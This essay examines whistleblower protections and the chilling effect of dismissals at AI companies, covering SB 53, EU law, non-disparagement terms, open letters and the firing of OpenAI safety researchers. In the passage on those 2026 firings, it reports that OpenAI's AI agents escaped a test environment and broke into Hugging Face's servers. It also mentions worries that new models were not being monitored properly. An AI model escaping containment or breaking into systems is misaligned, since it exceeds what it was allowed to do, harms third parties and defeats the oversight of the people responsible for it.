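The argument about whether directors are covered recipients would be the same as before, since both laws refer to a person with authority over the employee. However, SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic danger or violations, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every three months. The only exception is for an officer or director whom the report accuses. A company would struggle to defend warning an employee for telling the board something the company must now tell it.

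The causation rules are the same as in section 1102.6, so the alleged remark about the prior warning would help him just as much. A judge could also order temporary relief before the case is decided, and would have to consider the chilling effect on other employees when doing so.

SB 53 would have been more likely than the older law to protect the security memo, but only if the memo described how theft could lead to mass harm or how the company had broken a promise in its published framework. SB 53 would not have protected the other three acts, because it does not cover reports to outside researchers, think tanks or journalists.

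### What the lack of a ruling means

No court is known to have ruled on the OpenAI dismissals of April 2024 or the Meta dismissals of February 2025, so neither company has had to prove its reasons in court, and nobody has tested there whether an individual director counts as a person with authority over a researcher. The lack of a ruling is weak evidence of who was right, because many American employers send disputes to private arbitration and others settle before a judge rules.

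Aschenbrenner may also have little to gain from suing. The penalty under section 1102.5 is at most $10,000 per violation. He could also claim damages, but he started an investment firm soon after he was fired and might struggle to show large lost earnings. California generally allows three years for such a claim, so he could probably sue until about April 2027.

### Newer laws elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Like SB 53, they impose safety duties on large AI developers, which gives employees more violations to report. The two states' general whistleblower laws, unlike section 1102.5, already protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when no law is broken. Illinois's law explicitly covers reports to board members. If Aschenbrenner had worked in Illinois under the current law, he would mainly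 have had to show that he believed in good faith that the theft of OpenAI's models was such a danger.

European law deals with poor security more directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, so a memo like Aschenbrenner's could describe a violation without predicting a catastrophe. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, usually if they first told the authorities and nobody acted, or if the public is in imminent danger. But the directive is unlikely to protect an employee in San Francisco. Section 1102.5 would not protect that employee for reporting a breach of the AI Act alone either, because it covers only violations of American law.

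The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably have helped Aschenbrenner most. Senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). According to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, it would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities as well as violations, either internally or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress. The bill's definition of a vulnerability includes security failures that could let a foreign entity steal advanced AI, the subject of the memo.

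Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators hired to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI laws such as SB 53. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

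## What the dismissals signal to employees who might dissent

An employee deciding whether to raise a concern may know little about whistleblower law but will usually know that a colleague was dismissed. A **deterrent signal** is an event that makes people less likely to do something because they expect to be punished for it. Meta sent one deliberately when it announced its dismissals and said it expected more dismissals. OpenAI made no public statement about its dismissals in April 2024, but people inside and outside the company still drew conclusions from them.

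A **chilling effect** occurs when people keep quiet because they saw others punished. Some of this silence is what a rule against leaking is meant to produce, as when an engineer decides not to sell a product plan because Meta fired twenty people. The worry is that employees will also keep quiet about things the company allows them to say, or that someone outside it needs to know.

How widely a dismissal silences other employees depends partly on how well they understand what the company punished. Employees who hear only that someone was fired for "leaking" don't know what they are still allowed to say. Cautious employees will probably keep quiet even about things they are allowed to discuss, while reckless ones may not become any more careful.

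### Writing to the board

If Aschenbrenner's disputed account of the prior warning is right, an employee who writes to the directors can lose any leniency for a later mistake. That is worrying, but it is a narrower claim than "OpenAI fires people who write to the board", which readers could easily take from Transformer's headline. Aschenbrenner kept his job for at least three months after sending the memo.

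OpenAI has since set up an anonymous hotline, but anonymity would probably not have helped him, because he had already shown the memo to colleagues and some leadership, who would have recognised it. To stay anonymous, an employee has to avoid discussing a concern with anyone first, which makes it harder to find out whether it is justified.

### Consulting outside experts

Contact with outside researchers looks like the riskiest channel for dissent, because OpenAI has now fired safety researchers twice in disputes that involved it. In 2024, the only leak OpenAI specified to Aschenbrenner was a brainstorming document he had sent to three outside researchers. On 1 October 2026, the company confirmed that it had parted with three more employees, and its spokesperson spoke of a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*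 (2026).

The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI let two outside groups examine its internal records of the incident. They were Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini collected the reasons the three say OpenAI gave them:

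- Korbak, the technical contact for the outside investigation, says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking and denies it.
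- Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. The superalignment team thanked Greenblatt, among other outsiders, for comments on its 2023 paper. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the company suspected a leak of model designs. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an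 outside evaluator.

These firings strengthen the signal, mainly because they closely resemble Aschenbrenner's. The three researchers' letter to OpenAI, which the Associated Press quotes, describes Balesni as careful "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". Aschenbrenner says he did the same in 2023. A researcher at OpenAI who hears both accounts will reasonably doubt that checking a document for secrets is enough to avoid being fired.

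An employee could also conclude from the two cases that it is dangerous both to leave a record and not to leave one. Aschenbrenner used his work account, and OpenAI found the document there. If the report about the phones is right, OpenAI held it against the three that their messages had disappeared. The company has a fair point, because nobody can check afterwards whether such messages contained secrets.

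The dismissals don't show that OpenAI treats all contact with outside safety groups as a firing offence. The company invited METR and Redwood in, on 12 September Altman promised wider access for outside evaluators, and OpenAI repeated the commitment after the firings. The safer conclusion is that employees should get approval for each outside contact, preferably in writing, though even that may not protect them if Korbak's account is complete.

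On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. Specific answers would help employees understand what to avoid, even if the answers showed that OpenAI was right.

### Speaking to the press and in public

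Meta's message about leaking to the press is much clearer. Its rule against leaking applies whatever the leaker's intent, and it dismissed twenty employees for breaking it. There is no evidence that any of them had warned anyone about AI, so there is no reason to think Meta fired them for that, but it might not have spared them if they had.

OpenAI's cases provide less evidence about contact with the press. Aschenbrenner's alleged leak did not involve journalists, and nobody has said what Izmailov's alleged leak involved. Forlini reported that the three researchers fired in 2026 deny being the source of a 1 September article in The Information about whether OpenAI could still monitor its latest Astra model.

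In September 2026, OpenAI staff were freely giving opinions in public, which reveals no secrets. Balesni posted on the 10th that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI fired both men about three weeks later, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) then collected their posts.

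Colleagues are bound to notice that OpenAI fired the three employees around the time they posted their views. But other employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were posting similar views in the same weeks, so the posts alone would not explain why OpenAI chose these three. OpenAI says it did not fire them for speaking out, and the evidence does not show that it fires people for their opinions. Still, an outspoken employee might sensibly be more careful than others with documents and chats.

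### Speaking after leaving

A **non-disparagement agreement** is a promise not to criticise a former employer, often given in return for money or shares. On 17 May 2024, three days after Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. She wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company "for the rest of their lives", and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

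Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised the company, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned by staying long enough. Piper thought this equity was likely worth millions of dollars. A severance deal normally offers departing employees something extra for their silence, whereas OpenAI's terms threatened to take back pay for work they had already done.

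Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The first part of his reply offers little reassurance, because OpenAI would have had no reason to take back equity if everyone had complied with the provision.

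On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also released most of them from their non-disparagement promises. There is some uncertainty about who was not released, because anyone still bound by the original terms would not have been free to say so.

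Aschenbrenner's position was slightly different because, as he told the Dwarkesh Podcast, OpenAI fired him just before his cliff and none of his shares had vested. The company still offered him shares worth "close to a million dollars" if he signed, and he refused because, he said, "freedom is priceless". OpenAI was offering him money for silence, which is closer to ordinary severance than to taking back equity he had already earned. He drew much the same distinction, saying that it was "pretty rough" to attach such conditions to vested equity but that a severance agreement might be different.

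So much is known about his case because he refused to sign. Patel asked whether someone who had signed could have given the same interview, and Aschenbrenner answered, "Quite possibly not." Terms like these distort the public record, because satisfied employees lose nothing by signing, while critics have to give up money to speak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty people leave a company, ten satisfied and ten critical, and that eight of the critics sign because they need the money. The public can then hear from ten satisfied people and two critics, so critics make up only 17% of those free to speak, even though they were half of those who left.

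The two critics are also unlikely to be typical. They may be richer than other former employees, more confident of finding other work, or angrier. When he gave the interview, Aschenbrenner was launching an investment firm with money from backers including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. A junior colleague with the same complaint and no such prospects might well have signed. Accounts by former employees who refused to sign can still be accurate, but many similar accounts could remain unheard.

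### A rough estimate of the cost

The simplest way to estimate the cost of dissent is to multiply the chance that it leads to dismissal by the value of what the employee would lose. The numbers below are invented and exclude lost salary. The last row assumes the company can also cancel vested shares, as OpenAI's old exit terms allowed, and that the employee refuses to promise silence.

| | Junior employee, before the cliff | Senior employee |
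|---|---|---|
| **Chance of dismissal** | 5% | 2% |
| **Unvested shares** | $1 million | $4 million |
| **Vested shares** | None | $8 million |
| **Expected loss, unvested shares only** | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| **Expected loss, all shares** | $50,000 | $240,000 |

In this example, the threat to vested shares triples the senior employee's expected loss and does not change the junior employee's. OpenAI's policy change in May 2024 therefore probably mattered most to people who had been there for years, who are also likely to know the most.

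Expected loss is a poor measure of fear, though. A million dollars may be nearly everything the junior employee hoped to own, while a senior employee who has already sold some shares can lose several million and stay rich. Some losses are not financial. A foreign employee on a common type of American work visa usually has about 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country.

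News of a firing mainly affects how likely employees think they are to be fired for raising concerns. If a junior employee's estimate rises from 5% to 10%, the expected loss doubles, even if the real chance hasn't changed. Nobody outside these companies can work out the real chance, because that would require knowing how many people raised similar concerns and kept their jobs. Those people rarely make the news, so employees who rely on press reports will probably overestimate the danger.

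### Evidence for a chilling effect

On 4 June 2024, the day Aschenbrenner's interview came out, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for better protection. The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), said that "some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". It also noted that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

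They asked the companies to promise four things: to drop non-disparagement terms that covered concerns about risk; to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts; to support a culture of open criticism; and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that employees should try the anonymous process first once it existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

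How people signed the letter is more revealing than the statement about fear. Four of the thirteen signatories worked at OpenAI at the time, and all four signed anonymously. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at one of the companies. Anonymity makes a letter less persuasive, so the four presumably had a strong reason to withhold their names.

Thirteen people who chose to sign a letter about retaliation are not a representative sample of AI staff. The letter does not mention Aschenbrenner or Izmailov, and refers only to "the history of such cases across the industry". The signatories could have read about the two firings in the press, but their fear of retaliation could equally have come from OpenAI's exit terms, which had become public less than three weeks before the letter.

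The three researchers fired in 2026 were more direct, writing that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and that the way people at the company were talking about them was making current employees afraid to speak up. They had worked there until the week before and may have heard this from friends, but they were also defending themselves. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A manager would be unlikely to write that unless some staff suspected otherwise.

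Research on other industries suggests that fear of retaliation is often justified. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases exposed by a named employee, the employee said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their job significantly changed as a result. These are the employees' own allegations, and they concern fraud, which is illegal, whereas weak security at an AI developer may not be. The figure also covers only people who spoke up, so it cannot show how many others kept quiet.

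Firings unrelated to leaks may also affect colleagues. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the firing could discourage someone who was about to object to a product.

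Employees learn very little about what happens to dissenters from a dispute over someone who is joining a competitor. In January 2026, for example, Mira Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, told staff that it had dismissed co-founder Barret Zoph. Fortune (2026) reported this in the same week that OpenAI announced it was hiring him back.

OpenAI could measure the effect better than anyone outside the company. A fall in reports to its hotline after October 2026 might mean either fewer problems or more fear. A rise in the share of callers who refuse to give their names would be better evidence of fear.

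### Evidence that people still speak

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow down automated AI development. Over eighty times as many people signed it as signed the 2024 letter, which suggests that the earlier firings did not frighten AI staff into general silence.

But signing this letter was much less risky than what Aschenbrenner did. The signatories revealed nothing confidential and did not accuse their employers of a particular failure. Their number also protected them, because a company cannot easily fire hundreds of its engineers at once. The letter is good evidence that AI staff feel able to share a general worry in public, but much weaker evidence that one of them would report a specific security flaw alone.

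Somewhat better evidence comes from inside OpenAI. According to Constantin's summary of the House Democrats' letter, two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. So at least two people were still willing to raise concerns with management two years after Aschenbrenner's firing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Such a reply can also discourage people from speaking, even if no one is punished.

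The later careers of the two men fired in 2024 should reassure some employees. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund, which Goldman's profile put at about $1.5 billion in 2025. Izmailov later worked at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and at Anthropic, and joined the faculty of New York University. The accusation of leaking evidently did not make either man unemployable, even at companies with valuable secrets.

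Both men were unusually able researchers in a field where employers compete fiercely for such people. An office manager or policy analyst accused of leaking might have much more trouble finding work. It is also unclear how the twenty people Meta dismissed have fared, since Meta did not name them. That may have helped them, because a future employer could not find the accusation by searching for their names.

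### Whether resigning has replaced dissent from within

Many of the best-known criticisms of AI companies in 2026 came from employees who were leaving. In February a researcher left OpenAI over its plan for advertisements in ChatGPT and wrote in the New York Times that the ads could be used to manipulate people. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gaming with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models.

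Resigning protects a critic from being fired, and since May 2024 people leaving OpenAI have had less reason to fear losing their vested shares. But former employees must still keep the company's secrets. They also lose access to new information, so their criticism gradually goes out of date, and the colleagues who stay have one fewer ally in internal arguments.

Resignations do not necessarily show that employees are afraid to dissent at work. Someone who thinks their company is building something dangerous has a reason to leave even if it would never punish them for saying so. A departure also may not be a protest at all. Tech Brew (2026) treated the departures of February 2026 as a sign of a wider ethical problem, but they included Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba of xAI, whose public farewells were friendly.

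Resignations are much easier to see than internal objections, most of which never become public. The two warnings before the Hugging Face breach became public only because the breach happened. Resigning may therefore have become the most visible form of dissent without being the most common. Some of the people who resigned had probably objected inside their companies first.

### The employers' reply

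AI companies can answer that they have secrets worth stealing and must enforce their rules firmly to protect those secrets. Aschenbrenner would agree with much of this. A company that took his security memo seriously would watch its staff more closely and restrict what they could share. He objects to how OpenAI treated him, but with tighter security the company might well have found the brainstorming document sooner.

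The security risk is real. Free Press Journal reported that the 2026 firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. In these circumstances, a manager who learns that an employee is sending disappearing messages to an outsider cannot assume they are harmless. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI stressed in its statement on the firings how much its work depends on trust.

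Dismissal is a weak defence against a spy. The prospect of losing a cover job will not deter someone working for a foreign government, who will also take care not to leave documents in a work account. Limits on who can copy the weights would do more to stop that person, without relying on fear. The threat of dismissal works best on ordinary employees who want to keep their jobs, and they are also the most likely to notice a weakness and report it.

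A company can be strict about secrets and lenient towards people who report problems. American aviation regulators enforce their safety rules firmly, but they generally waive the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation, because they would rather know about it. An AI developer could similarly promise that a report to its board will never count against an employee in a disciplinary case. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI could still have punished him for the brainstorming document under such a promise, but with a warning instead of dismissal.
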